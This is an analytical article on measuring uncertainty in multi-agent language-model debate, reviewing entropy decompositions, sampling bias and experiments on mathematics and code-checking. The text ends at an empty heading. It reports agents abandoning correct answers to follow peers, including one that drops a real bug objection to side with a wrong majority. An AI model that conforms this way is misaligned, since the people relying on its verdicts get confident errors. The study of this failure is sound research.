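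Some questions leave out details that a model can't work out from the prompt. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter movie came out but doesn't name a country. A model that gives several dates may be responding sensibly to an incomplete question.

The gem problem has no such gap. The chest holds 595 gems, so any variation in an agent's answer comes from how the model generates text. Qiao and colleagues attribute instability in mathematics mainly to random sampling, disruption from long prompts, and poor use of other agents' solutions.

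By the usual definitions, most of this would be epistemic, since a more capable model would give the right answer every time. Instability also depends on the sampling temperature. Qiao and colleagues used 1.0 for these measurements, and a lower temperature would usually make each agent's answers more uniform. With greedy decoding, instability would be zero by construction, and any difference between agents would count as disagreement. Qiao and colleagues say that the identity is exact but acknowledge that reading its two terms as epistemic and aleatoric is only a working convention.

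### One debate with three possible endings

Suppose a problem has two candidate answers, A and B, and A is right. Before the debate, one agent gives A 75% of the time and the other gives A 25% of the time. Their average is 50/50, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each agent's own entropy is 0.81 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of disagreement. The table compares this starting point with three possible outcomes of the debate.

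| Stage | Agent 1 gives A (%) | Agent 2 gives A (%) | Total (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Instability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Both nearly certain and right | 99 | 99 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Both undecided | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both certain and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement falls from 0.19 to zero in all three endings, so we can't tell from this alone whether the debate helped. Instability distinguishes the second ending from the other two. In that ending, the agents have become more alike, but their average answer, total uncertainty (1 bit) and individual accuracy (50%) are the same as at the start.

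The last ending scores best on every measure in the table, even though both agents are always wrong. Refining these measures would not fix this, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on which answer each belongs to. Two agents that each give A 1% of the time have the same total uncertainty, disagreement and instability as two that each give A 99% of the time.

### Errors that all the agents share

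Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe this blind spot precisely for ensembles. They use a model's loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the outcome that actually occurred. The part of the members' average loss that better prediction could remove is

average loss − minimum = (average loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − minimum),

where the pooled loss is the loss of the members' combined prediction. They call the first bracket the visible part, because combining the members recovers it. The second bracket is invisible to the ensemble and includes the mistakes all members share.

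Ravanbakhsh and colleagues apply this to next-token prediction, but it also works for the two-answer example, where the minimum loss is zero because the right answer is fixed. At the start, the agents' losses are 0.42 and 2 bits, which average 1.21 bits, while their 50/50 average prediction has a loss of 1 bit. The difference of 0.21 bits is the visible part, and the remaining 1 bit is invisible. If both agents end up giving A only 1% of the time, each has a loss of 6.6 bits, all of it invisible.

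They then measured how both parts change with model size. In the families of publicly available models they fitted, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces visible loss by about 24% to 37% and invisible loss by about 42% to 53%, so disagreement captures a larger share of the error in larger models. Ensemble members also disagreed less if they had shared more of their training before separating, and copies of one model share all of it.

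A single model can also repeat the same wrong answer many times. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied runs of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 in which the most common answer was wrong. They simulated independent answers, using the mix of answers the model had given to the same question in other runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on the GPQA science questions and 59% to 78% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For five open models, it reproduced nearly all the agreement on both tests.

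Most of that agreement can therefore arise because a model tends to repeat the same wrong answer to a given question. Agreement is still useful evidence, since Zhang and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85, depending on the test. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding other models doesn't reliably prevent agreement on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues cite the study of correlated errors, which found that different models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong.

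### Two ways to collect the samples

Qiao and colleagues describe two designs for estimating the agents' answer distributions. In the first, the software pauses the debate at each round and samples every agent several times with the same prompt. It then continues the debate with one of the responses from each agent. This design measures how much an agent's answers would vary if it answered repeatedly at that point.

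The second design runs 16 debates on the same problem in parallel. Each agent gives 16 initial answers, and the software starts one debate from the two agents' first answers, another from their second answers, and so on. After that, each agent gives one response per round in each debate, and the software counts each agent's answers across all 16. If the design followed every sample instead, the number of branches would grow rapidly.

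The designs give equivalent initial samples but measure different things in later rounds, because each thread then has its own context. Applying the identity again, this time to one agent's distributions in different threads, gives

instability = average entropy within a thread + JSD between threads.

Suppose both agents settle firmly on A in half the threads and firmly on B in the other half. An agent sampled repeatedly in any one thread would always give the same answer, so its instability in the first design would be zero. In the second design, it would be 1 bit.

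Combining the threads can also hide disagreement. Suppose agent 1 answers A and agent 2 answers B in half of the threads, and the reverse happens in the other half. This could happen if two different models each adopted the other's previous answer. The agents disagree in every thread, but each answers A half the time overall, so the second design yields zero disagreement and 1 bit of instability.

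The paper's pseudocode follows the first design, while the accompanying text describes the second. The main text also gives five responses per prompt for these experiments, but the appendix gives 16.

### How much disagreement sampling error creates

Small samples can create apparent disagreement. With only one response per agent, estimated instability is always zero, and any difference between agents counts as disagreement. Two copies of a model that each answer A half the time and B otherwise have zero true disagreement, but they would differ in half of all such trials, so their estimated disagreement would average 0.5 bits.

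More samples reduce this error without eliminating it. A small sample tends to miss some possible answers, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With *S* possible answers and *n* samples, the usual estimate of entropy is too low by about (*S* − 1)/(2*n*) nats on average, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives. Estimated instability, with *K* samples per agent, is therefore too low by about (*S* − 1)/(2*K*). If the *N* agents are identical, total uncertainty is too low by only (*S* − 1)/(2*NK*), because its estimate uses all *NK* samples. Disagreement is total uncertainty minus instability, so its estimate is too high by about

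(*S* − 1)/(2*K*) − (*S* − 1)/(2*NK*) = (*S* − 1)(*N* − 1)/(2*NK*) nats.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives a general formula for the error in estimated mutual information. With *N* agents, *S* answers and *NK* samples, this formula reduces to the same expression.

This error is especially important in same-model debate. In the prompt template that Qiao and colleagues published, every agent reads the same problem, the same labeled solutions from all agents and the same instructions. Two copies of one model given this prompt have the same answer distribution, so their true disagreement is by definition zero in every round, and any positive estimate is sampling error. This wouldn't hold if the software also kept each agent's own earlier messages in its prompt, or if it showed each agent only its peers' solutions, as Du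 and colleagues' procedure does.

The table shows how much disagreement the formula predicts for two identical agents.

| Samples per agent | 2 possible answers (bits) | 5 possible answers (bits) | 10 possible answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With 16 samples and ten possible answers, two identical agents would appear to disagree about as much as the 75/25 and 25/75 agents really do. The formula is only a first approximation. If all ten answers are equally likely, the exact average is 0.26 bits, not 0.20. Very rare answers add less error than the formula predicts. Averaging over many problems reduces random variation but does not remove the upward bias in estimated disagreement.

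The error is largest on hard problems, where agents give many different wrong answers, and it shrinks as they settle on fewer. Estimated disagreement between identical copies can therefore fall from round to round even though there was no actual disagreement to begin with. Such a drop in a same-model debate doesn't by itself show that the agents resolved a difference.

The formula also assumes independent samples, but samples from the parallel threads are not independent after the first exchange. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that many methods for measuring uncertainty assume independent data, which is unrealistic for agents that interact over several steps. For identical copies, the threads happen to reduce the error. Both copies in a thread read the same text, so if that text determines the answer, their answers match and the estimated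 disagreement is zero.

One remedy is to correct for answers missing from the sample. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) does this for semantic entropy, which groups responses by meaning before calculating their entropy. One method it builds on estimates the total number of possible answers from how many appear only once. If ten responses contain four different answers, two of which appear once, the estimate is 4 × 10/(10 − 2) = 5. The paper's method combines this estimate with a measure of how similar the responses are in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of multi-hop questions, it reduced the mean squared error of ten-response estimates from 0.68 to 0.45, measured against an estimate from 100 responses.

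Another option is to subtract the predicted error, as Bâ proposes, but this works badly when there are many categories relative to the number of samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested a correction of this kind on neural networks. The correction was small when each category had plenty of samples. When samples were sparse, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates below −3 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Other corrections also failed when samples were sparse, but less obviously.

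### Comparing different models or different questions

Comparing identical copies of a model can't reveal a mistake they all make, so some researchers compare one model with others. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar responses are in meaning, so its method also works for longer text. A model's instability is 1 minus the average similarity among its own responses. Its total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its responses and those of other models. Disagreement is again total uncertainty minus instability.

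If matching answers count as 1 and different answers as 0, the 75/25 and 25/75 agents each have an instability of 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. Total uncertainty is 1 − (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.625, which leaves 0.25 for disagreement. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this measure of disagreement describes one model relative to the others and can be negative. If a model gives A 60% of the time and the only model it is compared with always gives A, its disagreement is −0.08, because its answers match the other model's more often than they match each other.

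Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared total uncertainty, estimated from two responses by each model, with instability alone, estimated from ten responses by one model. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest instability, disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Comparing models therefore caught some confident errors that repeated sampling had missed.

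The improvement was much smaller in mathematics. When Hamidieh and colleagues rejected the most uncertain 20% of answers, accuracy on the rest of a multi-hop question set was 69.2% using total uncertainty and 66.2% using instability alone. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the corresponding figures were 54.2% and 54.8%, so the comparison with other models didn't help at that cutoff.

They also found that disagreement identified errors better on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right. When the models succeeded on different questions, a right answer often differed from the others' wrong answers and therefore looked uncertain. This is a problem for mixed-model debate, which can help most when one agent knows something the others don't. A system that treated every answer with high disagreement as unreliable might reject the knowledge that agent could contribute.

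Feng, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, vary the question instead of the model. They found that a model may confidently give a wrong answer to one version of a question and a right answer to another that requires the same knowledge. Repeating the original wording wouldn't reveal this inconsistency. Their method, DiverseAgentEntropy, estimates uncertainty after agents answer varied versions of a question and interact. It detected hallucinations better than methods based on repeated answers to the original question.

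### Objections to the epistemic and aleatoric labels

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the chosen model of the situation includes. A coin toss is often used as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance.

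Kirchhof and colleagues show that common definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite results. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two explanations of its data, and an event is certain under one and impossible under the other. These explanations disagree as much as possible, so the Jensen-Shannon measure is at its maximum. But if epistemic uncertainty depends on how many explanations remain plausible, it is almost at its minimum, because only two are left.

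They also cite research on standard prediction tasks in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. In one example, researchers applied the same entropy split to an ensemble of image classifiers, and the two terms ranked the images almost identically. Splitting uncertainty into two terms therefore doesn't guarantee that each provides separate information, and whether they do in debates has to be tested.

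Interaction makes the labels harder to apply. If a prompt doesn't specify which country the user means, a chatbot can't resolve the uncertainty from that prompt alone, but it can ask the user. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the same uncertainty can therefore seem irreducible at one moment and reducible over the whole conversation. They still see some use for the terms if researchers define them and explain the purpose of their measurements. In a debate, instability given one prompt may likewise disappear when the next prompt includes another agent's solution.

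Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each for several different quantities. One meaning of epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which a model's uncertainty would fall if it learned from unlimited new data. The entropy-based disagreement term only estimates that amount, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. In multi-agent debate the models don't learn from new data, so a fall in disagreement between rounds doesn't directly measure that amount either.

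Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can contradict its usual definition as reducible uncertainty. In his example, a model must predict a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but its training data contains only unrelated coin flips. Knowing the hidden bit would remove all uncertainty, so the measure counts the whole 1 bit as epistemic. More training data of the same kind would never reduce this uncertainty, although a single observation from the right source would remove it.

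Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can fall to zero while this kind of uncertainty remains, because training can lead every member to the same prediction. In the hidden-bit example, every member could learn to give both values a probability of 50%, so their predictions would be identical but the answer would still be uncertain.

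## What does the split show in debates on mathematics problems?

Qiao and colleagues measured disagreement and instability in two-agent debates on a subset of the MATH competition problems. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families, pairing some with a copy of themselves and others with a different model. The debates ran for five rounds with no assigned roles. There was no final vote, so every accuracy figure is for individual agents.

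Their revision prompt, which differs from the one Du and colleagues wrote, includes both agents' latest solutions and an instruction to "recognize which one is right". An agent that finds a right solution should summarize it and give its answer. Otherwise, it should write a new solution. Agents that follow these instructions will often finish with an answer they have just read, so the prompt itself pushes them toward agreement.

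### Disagreement fell whether or not debate helped

Qiao and colleagues sorted the debates into successful, neutral and failed ones, and found that disagreement generally fell from round to round in all three groups. They conclude that debating agents move toward consensus whether or not the consensus is correct.

We can learn very little from the fall in measured disagreement for same-model pairs, because any measured disagreement between identical copies is sampling error. The fall is more informative for mixed pairs, where the models can actually differ.

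Mixed pairs, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, also started with more disagreement than same-model pairs. Apart from sampling error, two copies of the same model start with no disagreement, so a mixed pair can't start with less. Qiao and colleagues interpret the higher starting value as greater potential for improvement, but it doesn't show whether the second model knows something useful or just makes different mistakes.

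### Instability tracked the outcome

Instability stayed low or fell in successful debates, and stayed high or rose in failed ones. The failures often involved weaker models, such as those in the Llama family, whose answers became more scattered as the debate went on. Qiao and colleagues think that reading another agent's solution did these models more harm than good, for example by reinforcing a false claim. They say that in neutral debates the harm and the benefit canceled out and accuracy stagnated.

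Part of this pattern follows from how entropy is calculated, so it would appear even if this account were wrong and instability did not cause failure. An agent that gets a problem right half the time has an answer entropy of at least 1 bit. An agent that is right 95% of the time can have an entropy as low as 0.29 bits, and its entropy stays below half a bit even if the remaining 5% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers. A debate that makes agents reliably right therefore has to end with low instability, whatever made them right.

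An agent that keeps giving the same wrong answer also has low entropy, so low entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct. *Uncovering Confident Failures* describes this problem for repeated sampling in general.

Model ability could also explain both measurements. A model that is poor at algebra may give scattered answers and also fail to follow another agent's solution. Its debates would then have high instability and low accuracy even if neither caused the other. Long prompts could also explain both, because they may confuse a weak model and make its answers vary.

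One test of cause would be to lower the sampling temperature in the failing Llama debates, which would make the answers less scattered. If scatter was the problem, accuracy should recover. Another test would keep an agent's question and first answer fixed and vary only the length of the solution it reads. Without such changes, comparing pairs of models can't separate the effects of scatter and length, and there are few pairs to compare. Seven models allow seven same-model pairs and 21 mixed ones, and the published charts show a selection that Qiao and colleagues call representative.

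Instability can be a sign that a debate has failed even if it didn't cause the failure. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty within agents, between agents and in the final output, and they report that these measures reliably indicate when a debate has collapsed into a decision based on faulty reasoning. Someone running a debate could use the measures to decide which answers to check, but not to work out how to repair the debate.

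### Rising accuracy with rising token entropy

In debates between two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy and token entropy rose together. This seems paradoxical, because one would expect a more accurate model to be more certain of what it writes.

Differences in wording may explain the rise. In the first round, the agent only has to solve a problem. In the second, it can start by summarizing one solution, criticizing the other or working through the problem again, and all three openings can lead to the same final answer. Qiao and colleagues treat the rise as an early sign that the debate is causing instability, which is also possible.

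### How often answers flipped

Qiao and colleagues also measured the share of responses that flipped between the initial answers and the first round of debate. Stronger models had lower flip ratios. When two different models debated, their flip ratio fell between the ratios each model had when debating a copy of itself. Higher flip ratios were associated with higher uncertainty.

Much of this would happen even if the agents ignored each other. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of solving a problem and answers it twice independently. The chance that exactly one attempt is correct is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% for *p* = 0.5 and 18% for *p* = 0.9. A strong model therefore flips less often because it is usually right both times. An agent whose answers vary will also flip more often than one that repeats itself, with or without a debate.

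The ratio also combines helpful and harmful flips, but the change in accuracy depends on the difference between them. If 10% of responses flip, accuracy could rise by 10 points, fall by 10 points or stay the same. The ratio doesn't count cases where an agent replaces one wrong answer with another, although the agent's answer is unstable.

### Evidence that shifts the odds

To explain why the same exchange can help one agent and mislead another, Qiao and colleagues treat the other agent's solution as noisy evidence. If *h* = 1 means that an agent's answer is right and *h* = 0 that it is wrong, then for a problem *x* and a debate context *c*,

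log [*p*(*h* = 1 | *x*, *c*) / *p*(*h* = 0 | *x*, *c*)] = log [*p*(*h* = 1 | *x*) / *p*(*h* = 0 | *x*)] + log [*p*(*c* | *h* = 1, *x*) / *p*(*c* | *h* = 0, *x*)].

The left side is the agent's log odds of being right after reading the context. The first term on the right is its log odds before reading the context. The last term is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the context if the agent is right divided by its probability if the agent is wrong.

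An agent with a 40% chance of being right has odds of 2 to 3. A context with a Bayes factor of 3 triples these odds to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. A context with a factor of one third lowers the original odds to 2 to 9, an 18% chance. In natural logarithms, the agent starts at −0.41, the first context adds 1.10, and the second subtracts 1.10. A positive change makes the agent more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the correct one, and a negative change makes the reverse switch more likely.

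The equation is Bayes' rule, so it holds for any consistent set of probabilities. It doesn't predict which solutions will help. In practice, one would have to calculate the factor from the change in accuracy it is supposed to explain. Zhao and colleagues came closer to measuring such an effect independently by changing only the message an agent read.

Taken literally, Bayes' rule also implies that debate can't raise accuracy on average. Suppose the agent receives a helpful message on 75% of the occasions when its answer is right and on 25% of those when it is wrong, and a misleading message otherwise. The helpful message then has a Bayes factor of 3 and the misleading one a factor of one third. With a 40% chance of being right, the agent receives the helpful message 45% of the time (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25). Its average accuracy afterwards is

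0.45 × 66.7% + 0.55 × 18.2% = 40%,

which is where it started. Choi and colleagues' model of agents that count answers gave the same result.

The agent's average accuracy can rise only if helpful messages arrive more often than its own probabilities imply. If a better-informed partner sent helpful messages 60% of the time and the agent responded to each message as before, its accuracy would average 47%. This is a reason to expect a partner that is better at mathematics to help more than a copy of the agent would.

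### Does a different model add information?

Qiao and colleagues make a related argument for mixed-model debate. They define the epistemic gain from a message *m* as

*G*(*m*) = *I*(*φ*; *m* | *x*, *c*),

where *φ* is the agent's hidden belief about the problem, including the theorems it might apply, its plans and its candidate answers. *I* is again mutual information. As an earlier version of the paper states it, the theorem assumes that once the agent has a message from a copy of itself, a message from a different model adds at least as much information as one from a second copy:

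*I*(*φ*; *m*_other | *x*, *c*, *m*_copy) ≥ *I*(*φ*; *m*′_copy | *x*, *c*, *m*_copy).

It concludes that *G*(*m*_other) ≥ *G*(*m*_copy), so a message from a different model provides at least as much epistemic gain as one from a copy. The wording in that version is "strictly larger", but the inequality allows the two gains to be equal.

If the theorem's conclusion is about the total an agent has learned after two messages, almost all of it is already in the assumption. Suppose the first copy's message provides 0.5 bits, a second copy would add 0.1 and a different model would add 0.3. The totals are 0.6 and 0.8 bits. The conclusion that 0.8 is at least 0.6 is the assumption that 0.3 is at least 0.1, with 0.5 added to both sides. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to expect a different model to add more.

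If the conclusion compares single messages, as its formula does, it doesn't follow from the assumption. Suppose one copy's message identifies which of four equally likely plans the agent holds (2 bits), a second copy's message repeats this, and a different model's message settles a separate yes-or-no point (1 bit). The assumption holds, because after the first copy's message, the different model's message adds 1 bit and the second copy's adds nothing. But on its own, the different model's message provides 1 bit, which is less than the 2 bits a copy's message provides.

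In the conference version, Qiao and colleagues describe the assumption as a diagnostic condition. This narrows the theorem to what a second model must contribute for mixing to help, and leaves open whether a particular model contributes it. Nobody can check the condition directly, because *φ* is hidden, and Qiao and colleagues say it is computationally intractable for large models. Initial disagreement can serve as a proxy, but it also rises when the second model is wrong in an unfamiliar way.

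A larger epistemic gain doesn't have to mean higher accuracy, because a persuasive false solution can change an agent's belief as much as a correct one. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that debates between models of unequal ability sometimes lowered accuracy, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

### Same-model and mixed-model debate, round by round

Qiao and colleagues compared two pairs of untrained models on five sets of mathematics problems. One pair was two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, and the other was Qwen2.5-3B with the stronger Qwen3-4B. In the conference version of the paper, the weaker model's average score in the mixed pair rose from about 39% to 55%, close to the stronger model's initial score.

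In the earlier version, scores were lower and rose less, but the weaker agent again ended where the stronger one had started. The table shows individual accuracy from that version. Round 1 is the initial answers, so round 5 comes after four exchanges. MATH500 is one of the five sets.

| Agent | Average, round 1 (%) | Average, round 2 (%) | Average, round 5 (%) | MATH500, round 1 (%) | MATH500, round 2 (%) | MATH500, round 5 (%) |
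|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, first copy | 35.9 | 35.3 | 38.1 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, second copy | 37.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, with Qwen3-4B | 36.8 | 41.5 | 45.1 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 84.6 |

The averages give each set equal weight, although the sets differ greatly in size and difficulty. In the reported rounds, the models solved only one of the 60 problems from two years of AIME, which Qwen3-4B got right after debating. These low scores pull every average down. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems, the weaker agent in the mixed pair improved its accuracy from 37.5% to 60.0%. This gain of nine problems accounts for more than half of the rise in its average.

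The comparison is firmer on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-3B gained about 3.5 points when it debated a copy of itself and 14.6 points when it debated Qwen3-4B. The first gain is only slightly larger than the 2.6-point difference that sampling made to the model's initial score, which was 61.0% in one pair and 63.6% in the other. The second gain is much too large for sampling to explain.

When the experiment changed only the partner, the result changed too, but the new partner was both different and stronger. A test of whether difference itself helps would pair Qwen2.5-3B with a model from another family that solves about as many problems. The table also leaves out a debate between two copies of Qwen3-4B, so we can't tell whether the stronger model benefits from a different partner.

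These scores come from runs at a lower sampling temperature (0.6) than the uncertainty measurements (1.0), so they can't be matched exactly to the changes in disagreement and instability.

### Learning from the partner or copying it

The weaker agent could have made its first improvement without understanding its partner's reasoning. On MATH500, it started 11.6 points behind and gained 8.4 in one exchange. An agent that adopted its partner's answer on a random 72% of the problems, and kept its own on the rest, would gain the same amount on average. Copying every answer would have given it 75.2%, above the 72.0% it achieved.

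Copying can't explain all of the later improvement. If both agents had always used Qwen3-4B's initial answers, both would have scored 75.2%. By round 5, the weaker agent had reached 78.2% and the stronger one 84.6%. On some problems, an agent must have recognized a correct solution from the weaker agent or found a new one.

New solutions don't necessarily come from debate, since each round is also another attempt. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents revising alone often improved at least as much as debating ones, and Qiao and colleagues did not include this control. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained little from the same number of attempts, but Qwen3-4B may be better at finding its own mistakes. It may also have needed more than the 2,048 tokens allowed per response, and an agent that ran out could read its unfinished solution in the next round. Qiao and colleagues found only marginally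 higher accuracy with much longer limits, so the token limit probably explains only a small part of the gain.

Someone who only wants the answer could use the stronger model, Qwen3-4B, alone. A single response from it averaged 45.1%, which the weaker agent matched only after the pair had written ten responses per problem. Qwen3-4B averaged 50.6% after the debate, 5.5 points higher than with a single response. A fair test of the debate would compare that result with Qwen3-4B voting over ten of its own responses, or revising alone for the same number of rounds.

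### Two debates up close

Qiao and colleagues published shortened transcripts of one successful and one failed debate. In the successful one, two different models had to find the greatest integer less than (√7 + √5)⁶, which is 13,535. The first agent correctly expanded the expression to 6768 + 1144√35 and used 5.916 for √35, but miscalculated the total as 13,537.664. The other agent used an exact method to show that the expression is slightly less than 13,536, which gives the right answer.

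After one exchange, the first agent also answered 13,535. Qiao and colleagues say that its partner's critique helped it see the limits of numerical approximation. However, the agent's mistake was in the multiplication. Multiplied correctly, its approximation gives 13,535.904, which rounds down to the right answer. The critique also appears in the same round as the switch, so the first agent had read only its partner's original solution. In its new reply, it gives no derivation and misstates its earlier answer as 13,536. The full reply may have contained more, but from what remains, the agent appears to have simply adopted its partner's answer.

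The failed debate was between two copies of one model. The problem asks for the ratio of a sphere's volume to that of the cone it is inscribed in, where the cone has height 4 and base radius 3. The cone's sloping side has length 5, so the sphere's radius *r* satisfies *r*/(4 − *r*) = 3/5. This gives *r* = 3/2 and a ratio of 3/8. One agent initially answered 3/8, using the right formula but explaining it in a muddled way. The other used the height instead of the sloping side, which changed 3/5 to 3/4 and gave *r* = 12/7. It then divided by three twice when calculating the sphere's volume and answered 64/343. Its incorrect radius should have given 192/343.

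In the next round, both agents answered 64/343. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to blind conformity. The arithmetic supports that explanation, because the agent that had been correct repeated both of the other agent's mistakes, including the extra division by three. It had apparently copied the calculation without checking it, although its prompt also contained its own correct solution.

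## Are agents persuaded by reasoning or by the majority?

The agent that copied its partner's faulty sphere calculation was in a debate of two, so there was no majority to follow. In a larger group, an agent reads its peers' arguments and also sees how many of them disagree with it. If it then changes its answer, the transcript doesn't show whether the cause was the arguments, the number of peers, or only the prompt to answer again. To separate these causes, researchers have to supply one without the others, as Shu (2026) set out to do in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*.

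### Seven models checking code

Shu had seven models, each from a different provider and including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decide whether 600 short programs written by other models were correct. Running the full set of tests for each problem showed which programs worked. Shu calls the seven models judges, but they are debating agents in the usual sense because they read each other's verdicts and revise their own.

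In the blind round, no agent saw another's verdict. In each of the three debate rounds that followed, every agent read its six peers' latest verdicts, without names and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. If the software couldn't find a verdict in any response about a program, it permanently dropped that program. This left 291 programs with verdicts from all seven agents in every round.

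| Round | All seven agree (%) | 4–3 splits | Verdicts changed since last round (%) | Majority correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5 | 10 | – | 91.8 |
| Debate 1 | 95.2 | 2 | 11.8 | 92.4 |
| Debate 2 | 98.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 92.4 |
| Debate 3 | 99.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 92.4 |

Almost all the convergence happened in the first exchange. The exchange corrected individual agents, but the majority verdict improved on only two programs. The agents initially disagreed about 176 programs, and the majority was right about 160 of those, so most dissenters were wrong. Shu's counts imply that individual accuracy was at most 86% at the start and about 92% at the end. The majority verdict improved little because the majority had already outvoted most of these mistakes.

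Shu also checked the direction of the flips in the 323 programs with readable verdicts in the first two rounds. Of the 270 flips left after excluding six cases where the peers were tied, 260 (96.3%) went toward the majority the agent had just read. Conformity could explain this, but so could persuasion by sound reasons, because the majority was usually right.

### What each control isolates

Shu then reran the first exchange under three other conditions, starting from the same blind verdicts. The table covers the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

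| What each agent received | All seven agree (%) | Share of debate's rise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 43.2 | – |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| A request for a second careful look, without peers | 83.6 | 79.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9 | 100 |

In the second-look condition, agents answered again without seeing the majority's verdict, and this alone produced most of the convergence. Agents that changed their verdicts here must also have moved mainly toward the majority, because unanimity could not otherwise have risen so far. Perhaps many of the dissenting verdicts were slips that the agents corrected on a second reading.

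Seeing the peers' real verdicts added 6.0 percentage points over a second look alone, and seeing their reasons as well added a further 4.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). The 91.5% in the table overstates the effect of bare verdicts relative to reasons, because it includes the 79.6% that required no peers. In this experiment, votes and reasons each had a small effect of similar size.

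Reasons might have had more effect if agents had read them in full. They were cut to 400 characters, or about 65 words, which is enough to name a suspected bug but often not to trace it through the code. Agents could also write only 400 tokens. On the other hand, adding reasons makes the prompt longer, so some of the 4.3 points may come from the added length. Shu didn't test reasons without verdicts.

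The random verdicts tested whether agents follow labels that carry no information. Each had an 82% chance of reading "correct", the same share as in the blind round, and 410 of 458 flips went toward the random majority. But agents that merely became more lenient on a second look would have produced the same result, because with six such labels, about 99% of the majorities read "correct". Better evidence that labels matter is that agents were less unanimous with random labels than with no labels.

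The agents also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading real peers, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The seven models ranked in almost the same order with random peers. Some models may be easier to sway, but a model that is often wrong will also be in the minority more often.

### Errors that lose their warning sign

In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the agents were unanimous on 8 of them. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and the agents were unanimous on all 22. In one case, an agent that had found a real bug dropped its objection and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

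Shu measured how this loss of disagreement affects an outside check's ability to change the majority. The check ran a fixed fifth of each problem's tests, and its result replaced each of the seven agents' votes in turn. Replacing one vote can change the majority only if the split is 4–3. On the blind verdicts, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the majority, all from wrong to right, and none changed it after any round of debate.

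Those eight changes came from only two programs, so the benefit that debate removed was very small. It was probably larger before so many programs dropped out. Of all 600 programs, 98 had 4–3 splits, and the check raised accuracy on those by an average of 5.8 points, or about one point overall, though the confidence interval includes zero.

Letting the tests overrule the agents didn't solve the problem. When the tests could overrule only close votes, they corrected the verdicts on two programs before debate and overruled none after it. When they could overrule any vote, only one in three of their changes after debate was right. Shu therefore recommends running the tests before agents see each other's verdicts, and even before asking them to reconsider their own.

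Batra and colleagues expressed the loss of independence as a number of voters. If *ρ* is the correlation between three agents' correctness, their votes correct errors about as well as

3 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

independent votes. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate brought this down to between 1.02 and 1.07, depending on the model. Agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds still counted as 1.70 to 2.10 voters.

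### The programs that dropped out

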